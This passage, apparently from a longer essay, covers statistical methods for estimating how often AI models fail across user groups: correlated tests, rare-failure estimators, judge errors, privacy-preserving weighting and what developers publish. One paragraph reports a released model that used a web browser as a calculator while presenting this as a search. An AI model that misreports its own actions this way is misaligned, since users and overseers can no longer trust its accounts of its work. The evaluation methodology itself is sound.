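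| Correlation | 3,000 conversations are worth about | Rough upper limit on the failure rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 users | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 users | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 users | 5% |
| 1 | 30 users | 10% |

Other kinds of tests suggest that the correlation can be high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 when models repeated the same coding tasks. The correlation may be different for personas, since a user simulator varies its messages from run to run.

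Small changes to a persona, such as giving the gravity theorist a new name and age, may not help much either, because they are a lot like changing the numbers in a math problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a model on sets of 100 math problems. When every problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one set to another. When the problems were ten variants each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Error margins that treated those variants as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

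Qiu also found that a pilot with 15 questions predicted the loss of precision well. A tester could try a similar pilot with personas, but if failures are rare, the pilot may contain none, and there would be no correlation to measure.

Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how often one persona triggers a failure. The American standards agency NIST makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of questions the set represents. Running the same 30 personas more often makes the estimate more precise only for those personas, not for the wider population of users they represent.

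### Estimating failures too rare to count

Heavy users may need a much stricter limit on failures per conversation because they have more conversations. Suppose a developer wants each user's yearly chance of a serious failure to stay below 1%. For someone with 20 conversations a year, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 tests without a serious failure to establish. For someone with 2,000 conversations a year, the rate has to be below 1 in 200,000, which takes about 600,000 such tests.

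*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate such rates with fewer tests. The researchers start with a model that extra training has made safer and compare its word probabilities with those of the original model. They then shift the probabilities in the direction opposite to the training's effect until the failure is common enough to count, and use the result to calculate the safer model's rate. In one test case, the model sometimes checked a secret token in a way that could leak information to an attacker. With about 1,000 labeled replies, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate that the researchers measured directly.

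*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind stratified sampling inside a single reply. The software pauses many replies partway through and makes extra copies of those that seem to be heading for a failure. If five of 100 unfinished replies look dangerous, it might continue them as 50 copies. The copies together still count for 5% of the total, so each counts for 0.1%. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased, even if the software is bad at guessing which replies are dangerous.

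Both methods need access to the model's internal calculations and estimate how often a given prompt leads to a failure. Neither measures how many users send such prompts, so the developer still has to choose the user groups and work out how much weight to give each one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues look across many prompts instead. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as real ones, so it can't forecast the gravity theorist's risk if the sample contains nobody like him.

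### Finding groups nobody has thought of

The developer in the invented example already knew that heavy users were a group worth testing. In practice, the risky group might be one the developer hasn't thought to test, such as people who use the assistant at night or people who have nobody else to check their work. Even among heavy users, the failures could be concentrated in a smaller group. The average failure rate would still be 2% if the assistant failed 40% of the time with one heavy user in 20 and never with the rest.

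Testers can most easily start with known risk factors, such as the vulnerability and reliance that Sharma and colleagues rated, or the lost sleep and isolation in the case reports. But testers who relied only on these would probably miss harms such as over-trust in a coding agent.

Records of real use can reveal groups of users that nobody has reported, and a tester could look for them with the clustering method of Mehri and colleagues. The tester can then weight each cluster by its share of real conversations. A cluster with many real users but few simulated ones is a gap in the test. A common writing style isn't necessarily a risky one, though, so the tester still has to test the clusters for risk.

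Incident reports can suggest which groups are at risk of severe harm, but not how large those groups are or how often the assistant fails them. Testers can also search for failures directly, by having people or models adapt their messages until the assistant does something harmful, and then look for what the successful attempts have in common. This search doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary users. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the same search finds the fault in a model known to have it.

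Some tests should always go to people drawn at random from all users, in case all these sources have missed a group. This is only a partial safeguard, because a group that makes up 0.1% of users has about an even chance of being absent from a random sample of 700.

### Too many groups and too much profiling

Dividing users by six yes-or-no traits, such as whether they write code or use the assistant at night, produces 64 groups. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in every group would take about 192,000 independent tests.

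Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a tester compares 20 groups that all have the same true failure rate, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The tester can retest any flagged group with new users before reporting that it is at risk. If a group has to be flagged in both rounds, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%.

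Mistakes by the judge can also distort the comparison. Suppose the judge catches every real failure in the invented example but also wrongly flags 0.5% of good conversations. The measured failure rate would then be 2.5% for heavy users and 0.55% for the others, so a 40-fold difference would look less than fivefold. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that a judge's reliability is rarely uniform, so the tester should estimate its errors separately for each group. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that testers can save human effort by reviewing fewer conversations where the AI judge agrees well with people and more where it doesn't.

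Group results can also stigmatize people. A headline saying that heavy technical users are 40 times as likely to encounter a failure might lead an employer to treat its programmers as unstable, even though 98% of heavy users' test conversations went well. It would be fairer, and probably more useful to a developer, to describe the circumstances that make a failure likely, such as working through the night with nobody to check the results.

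To weight the groups, a company needs to know only each group's share of users, not which users are lonely, ill or short of sleep. Software could link each account's conversations, count the accounts in each group and discard the labels, withholding any count so small that it might identify someone. A survey of volunteers could cover sleep and isolation, which are hard to judge from logs. Volunteers may differ from other users, which would make the weights less certain, but this seems acceptable if it avoids keeping a psychological profile of every customer.

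### Correcting the groups and weights after release

OpenAI has tested how well it can predict a model's failures before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted failures of 20 kinds. They repeated the count on real traffic after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and found 35.2.

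This method takes its mix of conversations from real use, but the researchers included only part of that use. They left out business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and all conversations with attached files. The sample therefore misses many programmers, as well as the gravity theorist's conversations when he uploads his data. In a separate experiment, the researchers simulated coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, who may not resemble other programmers. The method also can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could over-sample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards.

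Monitoring after release can show whether a change in the overall failure rate comes from a change in who uses the assistant or from a change in the assistant itself. Suppose heavy users in the invented example grow from 1% to 3% of all users, and their failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. The overall failure rate doubles from 0.07% to 0.14%, and more than half of that increase comes from heavy users' larger share.

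For these updates, a developer should draw a new random sample from each group rather than rely on complaints. The drug safety review warns that many harms go unreported, that sales figures give only a rough idea of how many people took a drug, and that media attention or lawsuits can increase reports. Complaints are more useful for discovering a group that the tests left out. One sample after release isn't enough either. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next.

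### What to publish for each group

Readers can check a claim about safety only if they know how many users the developer tested and how many failures it found. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents from AI companies and found exact figures for both in only one result. None of the documents included how strongly repeated tests were correlated. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a refusal. But it had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

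For the invented example, a developer could publish a table like this.

| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | At least 20 hours a week | Less than 20 hours a week |
| Share of users, with the date measured | 1% | 99% |
| Independent users tested | 300 | 700 |
| Conversations per user | 1 | 1 |
| Failures | 6 | 0 |
| Measured failure rate | 2% | 0% |
| 95% upper limit | 3.9% | 0.43% |

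The weighted overall rate from these results would be 0.02%, below the true 0.07%, because the 700 other users happened to have no failures. A developer who published only the 0.02% would make the assistant look safer than it is and hide the problem among heavy users. The upper limits show that heavy users have a serious problem and that the test included too few other users to estimate their failure rate precisely.

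The developer should also state whether the users were real or simulated, how it checked that simulated users behave realistically, what counted as a failure, and how often the judge was wrong in each group. The table should also include groups the developer did not test, with zero as the number of users.
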